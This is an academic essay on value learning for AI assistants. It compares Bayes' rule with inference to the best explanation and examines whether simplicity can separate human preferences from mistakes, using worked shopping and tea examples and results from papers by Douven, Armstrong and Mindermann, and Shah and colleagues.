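Hardly anyone will offer a shopping assistant such bets, so ordinary decisions are a better test. Suppose the assistant can either buy more anchovies for Ben or ask whether he wants them. Buying scores 1 if he wants them and −3 if he doesn't. Asking scores 0, because the question carries no penalty and Ben then does his own shopping. If p is the probability that he wants anchovies, the expected score for buying is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 0.75. At 0.68 the assistant should ask, but the bonus raises p to 0.76, so it buys.

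On the original figures, Ben takes anchovies on 140 of every 1,000 trips. He wants them on 95 of those and has misread the label on 45. An assistant that buys every time scores 95 − 135 = −40, while one that asks scores 0. More generally, a learner judging by its starting probabilities can't expect any other way of updating to lead to better decisions than Bayes' rule. I think this is a much better argument than the one about bookmakers.

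The bonus also makes the assistant reason as if Ben made fewer mistakes. The assistant's figure is that he misreads one label in 20, but with the same priors, Bayes' rule would give 0.76 after this reach if he misread one in 30. Adding the bonus therefore amounts to ignoring a third of his mistakes, even if somebody has counted them.

However, the guarantee for Bayes' rule depends on the learner's own starting probabilities. If Ben really misreads only one label in 40, the correct figure is 0.81, so the assistant should buy, and the bonus leads it to the right decision by accident. In value learning, many of the starting probabilities are guesses, so departing from Bayes' rule will sometimes help, but the designer can't use the rule to work out when.

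### Explanation as a source of probabilities

Peter Lipton accepted Bayes' rule but denied that it makes explanation redundant. The rule calculates new probabilities from priors and likelihoods, which people have to supply. Lipton proposed that they use explanatory judgment to set the priors and, when nothing else determines them, the likelihoods.

This describes what designers of value learners often do. Even if nobody has counted how many people who want tuna also buy mayonnaise, a programmer can see that a plan to make tuna salad would explain both purchases, and so give the mayonnaise a high probability if Ben wants tuna. Dellsén similarly views abductive reasoning in science as a collection of strategies for approximating probabilistic reasoning. How demanding the strategy must be depends on its purpose. A scientist can use a less demanding strategy to pick a theory for further study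 than to become confident that it is true. Likewise, an assistant can use a less demanding strategy to decide whether to ask Ben about tuna than to decide whether to buy it for him.

Lipton's proposal is vague about how much weight explanation should get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical neighbour who thinks explanation has nothing to do with truth, but who happens to give the best explanations even higher priors than an admirer of Lipton would. It isn't clear whether the neighbour should lower, raise or keep those priors under Lipton's proposal.

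Jonathan Weisberg makes the more definite suggestion that explanatory considerations favour some ways of dividing up the possibilities over others. The division matters because a learner with no relevant information might give each possibility an equal prior. Anchovies would then get one half if the list is "anchovies" and "tuna", but one third if it is "anchovies", "tuna for a salad" and "tuna for a cat". Weisberg admits that his suggestion doesn't yet determine how to weigh the lists that remain.

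Many Bayesians would answer that priors matter less as evidence comes in, which is often true when learning someone's tastes in food. But two reward functions that differ only by shaping keep the same relative probability however many observations the learner makes. For such pairs, the learner's conclusion always depends on its priors, so Lipton's proposal matters more in value learning than in many sciences, though this doesn't settle whether explanatory judgment deserves that much trust.

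Some defenders of explanation reject the usual strategy for fitting explanatory quality into a Bayesian framework. Lange argues against it in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*.

### Is explanatory power evidence?

Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, attack the idea from the opposite side. Let O be an observation, H a hypothesis, and E the statement that H would explain O if both were true. They argue that

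Pr(H | O and E) = Pr(H | O).

Once a person has taken O into account, learning that H would explain it should change nothing.

Their example is smoking. Suppose records show what share of people who got lung cancer after the age of 50 had already smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes. A doctor can use that share as the probability that a particular patient with such a cancer smoked that much. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a gene causes both. Whether smoking explains the patient's cancer depends on whether he was right, but the share of heavy smokers among the patients is the same either way, so the doctor's estimate should be too.

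Roche and Sober extend this to priors. A prior is usually the posterior from an earlier update, so if explanatory power made no difference to that update, it makes none to the prior. The remaining priors are set before any observation. "Ben wants anchovies" will explain a lot if he takes the anchovies and very little if he takes the tuna. Until he chooses, they would say, nobody can call it a good explanation and raise its prior for that reason. This is a difficulty for Lipton, although a designer can still compare hypotheses by features that don't depend on the observation, such as their complexity.

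In *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, Climenhaga replies that the equality fails even in cases with frequency data. He argues that an observation of this kind supports a hypothesis only if some explanation links the two. In *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, Lange (2023) also rejects Roche and Sober's conclusion.

Ben's shopping can provide the kind of case their critics need. Suppose he fills a neighbour's order on one trip in five, and on those trips takes anchovies as often as on his other trips. When he is shopping for the neighbour, his reaching for anchovies is no evidence of his own taste, and the probability that he likes them stays at 0.10. If the assistant sees him reach for anchovies but doesn't know whose shopping this is, the probability is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.56. If it then learns that Ben is shopping for himself, it knows that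 a taste for anchovies would explain the reach. This explanatory fact is evidence that he likes them, because it raises the probability to 0.68.

Roche and Sober's equality holds for their doctor because the records already contain everything relevant. An assistant that doesn't know why Ben is shopping lacks some of the relevant information, but it still gets from 0.56 to 0.68 by Bayes' rule alone, treating the neighbour's order as one more unknown. So the critics can be right about explanation without that being a reason to add a bonus.

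The philosopher John Norton would look for the reason in facts about fish and shoppers. He argues that no universal rule of induction exists and that the famous inferences to the best explanation succeed because of particular facts about their subjects. Typically, the rival hypotheses conflict with the evidence or need unsupported assumptions. In *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Davey (2023) likewise argues that the general rule often misdescribes how people come to believe explanations, and that the evidence itself can justify believing them.

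On Norton's view, mayonnaise supports the tuna explanation because people put mayonnaise in tuna salad. It wouldn't support that explanation in a place where they didn't, even if one desire neatly explained both purchases. If designers of value learners followed Norton, they would collect facts about how people shop and make mistakes instead of refining a general score for explanations.

### Faster to the truth

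Douven supports the bonus with simulations. A computer tosses a coin whose bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The learner starts by giving all 11 biases the same probability and updates after each toss, either by Bayes' rule or with a bonus of 0.05 for the bias closest to the share of heads so far. For each bias, Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses and recorded when the probability of the true bias first passed 0.9.

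The rule with the bonus usually took fewer tosses to raise the probability above 0.9. For a coin that always lands heads, it took 14 tosses and Bayes' rule took 23. For most other coins, it was most likely to pass 0.9 at around the 100th toss, and Bayes' rule well after that. The rule with the bonus was also usually faster when Douven counted only the point after which the probability stayed above 0.9.

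The bonus speeds up learning but can make it less accurate, because it often goes to a false hypothesis. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the chance of this is about 75%. Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a learner's probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better. Averaged over the 500 tosses, the rule with the bonus did slightly worse than Bayes' rule for most coins, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Douven argues that the right balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation, and that designers can adjust the bonus to suit it, while Bayes' rule has nothing to adjust.

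Defenders of Bayes' rule object that this measure of speed also favors terrible rules. For example, a learner could wait for ten tosses, become certain of whichever bias matches the share of heads, and never update again. If it ever assigns the true bias a probability above 0.9, it does so at the tenth toss, which is sooner than either of Douven's learners usually does. With a fair coin, it is right about a quarter of the time and otherwise stays wrong permanently, which would be dangerous in a system that learns human values.

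They also object that a good Bayesian wouldn't always wait for a probability of 0.9. If a correct announcement earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, the Bayesian should announce a hypothesis as soon as its probability passes 0.5. A designer who wants faster decisions can lower the threshold for acting without changing the probabilities. I think this answers most of the argument from speed. In Ben's case, if the penalty for a wrong purchase were 2 instead of 3, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.67, and the assistant would buy at 0.68 with no bonus.

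Other simulations extend Douven's results. Trpin and Pellert, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, adapted his explanatory rule for learners who are only partly certain how each toss landed, and found similar advantages. Douven and Wenmackers, in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting* (2017), found that the explanatory rule outperforms Bayes' rule when learners also consider each other's opinions. However, both groups averaged their probabilities with those of like-minded neighbours. A thorough Bayesian would treat a neighbour's opinion as evidence of what the neighbour had seen, so the study didn't test learners who used Bayes' rule throughout.

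*Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors* (De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes, 2025) used a simulated stock market instead of coins. The learner had to work out which of 289 possible pairs of numbers described one of the traders' strategies. The researchers ran the market 10,000 times for each pair to find out which price patterns it tends to produce. They then compared Bayes' rule with several explanatory rules in 20 scenarios, which combined five true pairs, two versions of the market and two measures of success. One explanatory rule did best in 15 scenarios and Bayes' rule in three.

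The winning rule scores each hypothesis by Pr(E | H) × Pr(H | E) and rescales the scores to add up to one. The posterior Pr(H | E) already includes the likelihood, so this rule counts the evidence twice. For Ben, it gives a probability of 0.98 that he wants anchovies. Bayes' rule would give that figure if the assistant had seen him take them on two Thursdays, with independent chances of misreading, but it has seen him do so only once.

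Counting evidence twice helps when the evidence is typical of the truth. The evidence in this study was typical because De Pretis and colleagues gave the learners the outcome that the true pair made most likely, instead of drawing one at random. Their test left out unusual evidence like Ben's misread label. In each case, all the rules ranked the same pair first, so the choice of rule affected only how confident the learner was. That pair was wrong in eight cases out of ten. The researchers warn against sweeping claims for either side, since the winning rule sometimes came last and none of the data came from a real market.

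### What people gain from explaining

People do seem to give good explanations extra weight when they judge probabilities. In an experiment that Douven ran with Jonah Schupbach, participants saw two urns of 40 balls each, one with 30 black balls and the other with 15. The experimenter secretly picked an urn by coin toss and drew ten balls from it. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the draws so far and how likely it was that the experimenter had picked the first urn. The explanation ratings helped predict the probability judgments, even after the researchers controlled for the correct probabilities.

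When Douven reanalysed the data in 2016, he found that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be *more* accurate. This is good evidence that explanatory thinking can help people, but weaker evidence for building a bonus into a machine. A participant who updates too little on seeing a black ball will benefit from anything that pushes her towards the better hypothesis, whereas a computer can calculate the correct probability for an urn without that help.

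Other studies point the opposite way. Lombrozo found in 2007 that people can grossly overrate simple explanations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated its chance of happening. These results are compatible with Douven's. His two urns started with equal probabilities, so the urn that made the draws more likely was also the more probable one. But a simpler explanation can be less probable. Suppose the assistant knows that Ben dislikes anchovies, so a misreading is the more likely explanation. Someone with a strong preference for simple explanations may still conclude that he wants them, because that explanation doesn't require a mistake.

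### Accepting one explanation or keeping them all

Harman's original rule has no bonus and no probabilities. A person who finds the best explanation simply accepts it. An assistant that followed this rule with Ben would treat the anchovy explanation as true and buy, with the same expected loss as before.

Accepting an explanation can do more damage later. Suppose the assistant looks into Ben's basket and finds groceries that are 20 times as likely if he wants tuna. If it had left the probability of the explanation it accepted at 0.68, Bayes' rule would reduce it to about 0.10. But if it had raised that probability to one, no later evidence could change it, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability away from one. A learner that accepts explanations therefore needs some way to reopen the question, such as a record of the rivals it rejected.

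Keeping every possibility open also makes inference harder to compute. Thirty yes-or-no questions about what a person wants have more than a billion combinations of answers, and allowing for the person's false beliefs adds more. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, as it did for ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in two of the tasks that Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors set.

Keeping the full distribution often makes no difference to what the assistant does. If it only has to decide whether to buy a tin opener, it can accept either explanation of Ben's reach, because he needs one whichever fish he wants. If a wrong purchase does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.5, and with two hypotheses the assistant does just as well by accepting the more probable one. The full distribution matters when the best action depends on which hypothesis is true and one mistake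 is much worse than the other. It also matters when the assistant could ask a question, because a learner that treats its accepted explanation as certain has no reason to ask.

*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* proposes a middle position, in which people can accept explanations without giving up Bayesian probabilities. It rejects the Lockean thesis, which allows belief in anything whose probability passes some threshold. It prefers the Humean thesis, which also requires a belief to be stable, meaning that its probability stays high as the believer considers further possibilities. By that standard, an assistant that hasn't looked in the basket shouldn't accept that Ben wants anchovies, because one look could reduce the probability from 0.68 to 0.10. This seems a sensible rule for value learners, because it lets them drop doubts that no likely evidence would revive and keep those that a glance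 or a question could settle.

### A test for value learning

To test whether a bonus helps a machine learn what people want, researchers need people whose goals they know, so coins and simulated markets aren't enough. Researchers could ask shoppers to write down what they want before reaching a shelf of similar cans, and then let several learners watch them choose.

All the learners should consider the same hypotheses and start from the same guesses about tastes and misreadings. One would use Bayes' rule, and another would add a bonus for explanatory quality, with the size of the bonus chosen on one group of shoppers and tested on a different group at a different shelf. The important comparison is with a third learner, which uses Bayes' rule but corrects its guesses using the first group's data. If the learner with the bonus beats only the uncorrected learner, the bonus was making up for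 a bad estimate of how often people misread labels. If it also beats the corrected one, explanatory quality carries information about people that was missing from the probabilities.

The researchers should score decisions as well as probabilities, with a larger penalty for buying the wrong fish than for asking an unnecessary question. They should also give every learner the same computing time. Under that limit, a learner that accepts a few good explanations and checks them might beat one that tries to keep track of a billion possibilities, even if the bonus itself doesn't help.

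## Can simplicity separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

In the proposed test at the shelf of similar cans, shoppers write down what they want before they choose, so researchers can work out how often the shoppers misread labels. Outside the test, a learner has no such record and has to estimate people's mistakes from the same behaviour it uses to infer what they want. Sceptics about value learning argue that behaviour alone can't support both inferences, however much of it the learner sees.

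The alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated the problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem but thinks it is still wide open.

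The table lets the learner imitate the person perfectly, but to do better than the person, the learner has to know which actions were mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair". A crude model is good enough for driving from A to B, where people act fairly rationally, but he doubts that one would be good enough for designing a city. He also doesn't expect much help from asking what the human brain is optimising, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

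### Any wants can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a formal version of this worry. A pair (p, R), made up of a planner and a reward function, fits a person if p(R) is the person's policy. They show that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

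Take Ruth, who drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon. Suppose that she actually prefers coffee all day, but is half asleep in the morning and takes the jar nearest the kettle, which holds tea. At least five pairs fit what she does:

| Pair | How Ruth chooses | What the drinks are worth to her | What an assistant would serve, morning and afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Takes the drink she values more, or the nearest jar when half asleep | Coffee 1, tea 0 | Coffee, coffee |
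| Indifferent | Has tea and then coffee, whatever they are worth | Always 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes whatever has the highest immediate reward | Morning tea 1, afternoon coffee 1, otherwise 0 | Tea, coffee |
| Anti-greedy | Takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward | Morning tea −1, afternoon coffee −1, otherwise 0 | Coffee, tea |
| Opposite of the reasonable pair | Takes the drink she values less, or the nearest jar when half asleep | Coffee −1, tea 0 | Tea, tea |

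Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, and anyone can construct them for any policy. The greedy pair rewards Ruth for doing whatever she does, so an assistant that relies on it can only copy her. It also treats every means as an end, so if she fills the kettle, it implies that she wants a full kettle for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even slightly conflating means and ends leads to severe misalignment.

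Regret is how much less the chosen policy earns than the best policy would. By Ruth's real tastes, the best possible day is worth 2. The greedy pair leads to a regret of 1 and the opposite pair to a regret of 2, the worst possible for her.

An assistant that knows nothing about her tastes can't avoid regret by being cautious. If each drink can be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret for two drinks is 4. The assistant can keep its expected regret to at most 2 by tossing a coin for each drink, but no policy guarantees less. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally in 2017 that whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum.

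Bayes' rule doesn't remove the problem. To calculate how probable Ruth's behaviour is if she prefers coffee, a learner has to average over the planners she might have, which requires a prior over planners. Amin and Singh's remedy of watching a person in new environments doesn't help either, because the policy already specifies what Ruth would do in every situation.

### The length of an explanation

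A preference for simple hypotheses often makes learning possible despite theorems like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here, and their argument impressed a referee for NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted their paper. The referee thought the theorem itself added little to Everitt's result.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. A million repetitions of "tea, coffee" have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A list of the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it.

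The argument about the degenerate pairs has two steps:

1. Any pair that fits Ruth can be turned into her policy by one short instruction, which is to run the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy.
2. Her policy can be turned into any of the degenerate pairs by a few short instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else". So the degenerate pairs are not much longer than the shortest program for her policy.

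If each conversion takes 50 bits and the shortest pair that fits a real person takes a million, a degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

The reasonable pair and its opposite are even closer in length. In Ruth's case, a programmer can replace "max" with "min" in the planner and swap the values of tea and coffee in the reward. The new program is exactly as long and predicts the same drinks, but it represents Ruth as preferring tea.

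Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results only for programming languages that can express these conversions briefly. Ordinary languages seem to do so, but someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and everything else needs an enormous program. Switching from one language to another changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two languages. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a reasonable language.

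They also consider other measures of simplicity. A penalty for computing time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward, or only that of the planner, also fails because each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a hybrid could still pass, such as one that treats Ruth as indifferent in the morning and greedy in the afternoon.

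### Where the proof stops

A pair that is nearly as short as another can still be far less probable. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is 100 bits longer starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. If the reasonable pair were the shortest description of a person's behaviour, this prior could strongly favour it over the degenerate pairs. The sceptics must therefore also claim that the reasonable pair is clearly longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and argue for it informally.

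They argue that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every such effect. They also point out that people draw the line between wants and mistakes in different places. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to certain gambling puzzles are rational. Choosing one place to draw the line adds information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, people have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one.

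The argument from intricacy is weak on its own. Human behaviour is intricate too, so every accurate description of it will be long. If biases help produce the behaviour, the shortest program may have to include them anyway. The NIPS referee objected that an earlier version of the conjecture was a strong, unjustified assumption, but found the author response convincing.

The argument about where to draw the line is better. Suppose someone swaps Ruth's jars, and she then drinks coffee in the morning. A learner that prefers short programs will replace "tea in the morning" with "the nearest jar in the morning", which covers both arrangements. This is progress, because the learner has found what causes her choice. But the same short program fits whether she makes a mistake every morning or wants whatever takes the least effort at that hour, so the learner still can't distinguish between the two.

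Physicists could face a similar puzzle, since they could always say that the laws of nature are a list of everything that happens. They don't take this seriously, partly because such a list wouldn't help them predict the result of the next experiment. In Ruth's case, the learner already knows the result of every experiment on her behaviour, so another experiment can't help it choose between the two accounts.

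The opposite pair is the sceptics' best evidence because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair is the shortest, its opposite is about as short, and any small difference between them may reflect only whether the language's designer preferred to write about maximising rewards or minimising costs.

### Naming the mistakes in advance

One reply is to build known biases into the planner. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards.

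Suppose a hungry woman values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 16, and she divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. She starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café. The doughnut is then worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal is worth 16/6 = 2.7, so she heads for the café. When her route takes her past the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal, now two steps away, is worth only 16/3 = 5.3, so she goes in. If she could foresee this, she might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

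The researchers' program allows for people who foresee their temptations, people who don't, and people who have none. It infers a person's tastes, beliefs and type of planning together. In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, while a model that left out temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

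Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% said that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is close to an even split and only weakly supports the program. The researchers want a better standard than human guesses.

The normative assumption is that a person's real preference is the one she has before she discounts rewards that are further off. That seems right for a smoker who wishes he could quit. It is less clearly right for a woman who enjoys eating on impulse and would be annoyed by an assistant that steered her past every doughnut shop. The program treats the temptation of the doughnut as part of the planner because its designers put it there, but they could have put it in the reward instead.

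### Learning the mistakes from behaviour

Nobody can list every human bias, so researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used a neural network as the planner and trained it on simulated agents moving around small grids. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, took detours to avoid it, or were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each kind came in two versions, with and without random slips.

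All the learning methods assumed an agent plans the same way on similar grids. One method added the assumption that agents are close to optimal, so its network was trained first to imitate perfect planners and then to fit the data. Another was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The researchers then computed the best behaviour for each inferred reward and measured how much true reward it would earn. They also tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves after the walls had changed.

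| What the learner assumed | Share of possible reward, average over all agents | Correct predictions for perfect planners |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Agents follow the Boltzmann model | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Agents are close to optimal, with the details learned | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| The rewards on 7,000 grids are known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Only that agents plan alike on similar grids | 2.6% | 72.4% |

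The method in the last row predicted the agents best and understood their goals worst. This is Christiano's point in an experiment: a learner can become better at predicting people without learning anything about what they want. Shah told the interviewer Daniel Filan that the network effectively favours simple planners. So this method also tested whether a preference for simplicity could find the right rewards, and it found almost nothing. (A network's kind of simplicity isn't Kolmogorov complexity, so this illustrates the theorem rather than confirming it.)

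The learned planners also had a practical drawback, because the network only approximates good planning. For agents that planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that was given most of the rewards. But the exact program didn't allow for random slips, and it recovered just 8.7% for agents whose only fault was making them.

Adding the assumption that agents are close to optimal raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4%. This assumption is related to the philosophical principle of charity, and it excludes the opposite pair, in which an agent consistently chooses what it likes least. It was roughly true of these agents because the researchers had designed them to be close to optimal. It is least reliable for decisions that people handle badly, where they most need help.

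Knowing some of the rewards is safer, when possible. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. If someone wants to win, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning. The researcher then knows the reward and can study the mistakes. But to apply the results to career choices, for example, the researcher must assume that people make the same mistakes there as when collecting tickets. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

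### Looking at how people decide

A policy records only what people do, so another reply is to look at how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which two opposite goals explain the same decision. A player with a full house calls, although her opponent is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

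If the poker player were a computer program, one could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code separates the goal of winning from the goal of losing, as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. The parts of a human brain have no such labels, so a neuroscientist has to work out what each one represents.

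Even a complete and correctly labelled algorithm may not be enough to show what an agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier statement of the argument, describes a device whose whole algorithm is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keep pressing a different button. The switch might be like forced brain surgery, which stops the device from pursuing its real goal. It might be like a release from tiresome social duties, which lets the device pursue that goal. Or it might change the device's tastes. To choose between these accounts, an observer needs a view about which kinds of influence count as interference.

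Recent work applies the same question to the data that companies use to train chatbots. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models people who compare two answers without looking closely at everything in them. The log odds of choosing answer A over answer B are

log odds = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B).

The default covers habits such as favouring longer answers. Suppose attention is 0.2 and 60% of people choose A over B, which gives log odds of about 0.4. These votes fit A being better by 2 with no default, but they also fit B being better by 2 with a default of 0.8 in favour of A. Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit any set of votes in this way, so more votes of the same kind can't show which rewards are correct. A near-even vote may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people noticed.

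Xing suggests recording response times and where people look. If hardly anyone looked at the paragraph with the error, the votes are weak evidence of how much people mind it. Such data can show when attention was poor, but not that a person's real preference is the one she would have after examining everything. This approach takes that as a normative assumption, which is sensible for factual errors but more doubtful for jokes.

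### Watching people learn from their mistakes

A person who repeats a choice many times may gradually stop making mistakes. A reader's comment on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a small child who can eat either a cupcake or a cricket. The first time, the child eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, the child reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. An observer who assumes that people learn from experience can infer that the child prefers cupcakes without assuming that the first choice was rational.

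This works only up to a point. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines people whose choices improve until, on average, they lose almost nothing compared with choosing well from the start. In general, an observer can infer only which action such a person prefers in each state, not how the others rank. If the child always ends up with the cupcake, the observer never learns whether the cricket is better than a carrot. The assumption that choices improve also fails for habits that get stronger with practice. A person smokes more reliably after 50 cigarettes than after one, but not necessarily because he really wants to.

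Researchers can do better when the decision is simple enough. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer, from yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, how bad people consider one kind of mistake relative to another. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever their risk of a disease is above 20%. At that threshold, four patients in five don't need the treatment, so she must consider a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper gives conditions under which such trade-offs can be identified exactly, even from people who don't decide optimally. A doctor with the opposite preferences who always chose the option she considered worst would treat the same patients, but the paper assumes that no doctor does this, which makes its result useful.

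### Using the judgments people share

People constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and they often agree. Nearly everyone would say, for example, that Ruth doesn't hate every drink she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour, and a designer could try to give a machine the same ones.

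The normative assumption here is that common judgment settles what counts as a mistake. That is reasonable when someone misreads a label or chooses badly because they are sleepy. It is less reasonable where judgments vary with culture, or even with the order of the questions. A machine that relied on common judgment would also adopt any prejudices that most people share, such as those against people whose religion or way of life they find strange.

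Asking people directly helps only if the learner assumes that they usually mean what they say and know their own minds. If Ruth says, "I meant to have coffee", that assumption makes the remark evidence about her drinks, and the reasonable pair then looks much better than the greedy one. But her policy includes what she says, so without the assumption the greedy pair can explain the remark too, by giving her a reward for making it. Most people would accept the assumption, except when someone is being polite, is embarrassed or is selling something.

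### What would answer the sceptic

The other explanatory virtues have the same limitation as simplicity. All the pairs that fit Ruth account for the same behaviour with the same precision, so neither scope nor precision favours any of them. Fit with background knowledge favours the reasonable pair, but only because people's background knowledge already includes views about what others want. Explanatory virtues can help a learner find the causes of a choice, such as the nearest-jar rule, but the learner needs a further assumption to call one cause a want and another a mistake.

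*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that the usual versions of Occam's razor are imprecise and that their relevance to decision making is obscure. Kolmogorov complexity resolves much of the imprecision. The relevance to decisions remains a problem for value learning, because the shortest account of Ruth's habits may be useless for choosing her next drink even if it is ideal for predicting it.

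The sceptics are right that simplicity is not enough, but it may need only a few added assumptions. In Shah's grids, one plausible assumption accounted for most of the improvement. To answer the sceptics, researchers would have to show that a few such assumptions also work for real people. They could write the assumptions down before collecting data, then test them on people who make systematic mistakes and whose goals the researchers know independently. They should also try several reasonable versions of each assumption. If all the versions lead to the same advice, it matters little which one is correct, and if they don't, the assistant can ask the person about the point on which they differ.

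The assistant could ask Ruth in the afternoon, when she is wide awake, what she would like the next morning. If she says coffee, it can put the coffee nearest the kettle. It would still be assuming that Ruth knows best in the afternoon what she wants in the morning, but she can easily tell it if that is wrong.

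## What if the true goal is not among the candidates?

Every explanation of Ruth's mornings so far has been about tea and coffee. Suppose her kitchen is cold and she mainly wants something hot to hold. A small heater would then suit her better than either drink. A learner whose only candidates are "she wants tea" and "she wants coffee" will never suggest a heater, though it may become very confident in one of those candidates.

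In philosophy, a "bad lot" is a set of candidate explanations that leaves out the true one. The phrase comes from Bas van Fraassen's 1989 attack on inference to the best explanation. As Dellsén quotes him, the rule "only selects the best among the historically given hypotheses". We can't compare those hypotheses with ones no one has proposed, so the one it selects may only be the best of a bad lot.

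The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to a mismatch between the textbook rule's premise and its conclusion. The premise is only that one hypothesis explains the evidence better than the others on the list, but the conclusion is that this hypothesis is true. That inference is reliable only if the list usually contains the truth. Van Fraassen thought it implausible that people are that good at listing the right hypotheses.

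Every method except deduction can go wrong, so the mere possibility of error is a weak objection. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford strengthened the objection with cases from the history of science, and he calls it the problem of unconceived alternatives. In one case that Dellsén retells, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different theory of heredity in the nineteenth century, and all three theories were false. The chromosome theory explains heredity better, but nobody formulated it until the early twentieth century, so none of the three men could have considered it.

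Goals are easier to identify than the mechanism of heredity was, in that designers are people too and can list most of the reasons anyone has for buying fish. If they missed Ben's reason, he can tell them. But goals are also harder, because biologists needed to find the mechanism of heredity only once, while each new person may have a reason nobody listed.

### Why Bayes' rule doesn't notice

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup and a person pushes the arm off its path. The robot considers two goals she might have. Her push has a probability of 0.02 under the first goal and 0.01 under the second, compared with 0.1 if she were moving the arm at random. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the first goal a probability of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 0.67 and the second 0.33. The robot now favours the first goal, although both goals explain the push worse than random movement does.

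Before the division, the correction's average probability under the two goals was 0.015, which is suspiciously low. Dividing loses this information because it makes the posteriors add up to one, as they would if both goals had predicted the correction well. More evidence of the same kind makes the problem worse. After three such corrections, the first goal has a probability of 0.89, even though it still predicts the person's movements worse than random guessing would.

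Rewarding good explanations doesn't help either because, as Dellsén points out, nobody can give a bonus to a hypothesis that nobody has formulated. Setting priors by explanatory quality has a similar problem, because if some unknown hypothesis deserves some of the probability, the learner can't tell how much is left for the ones it knows.

### A place for "none of these"

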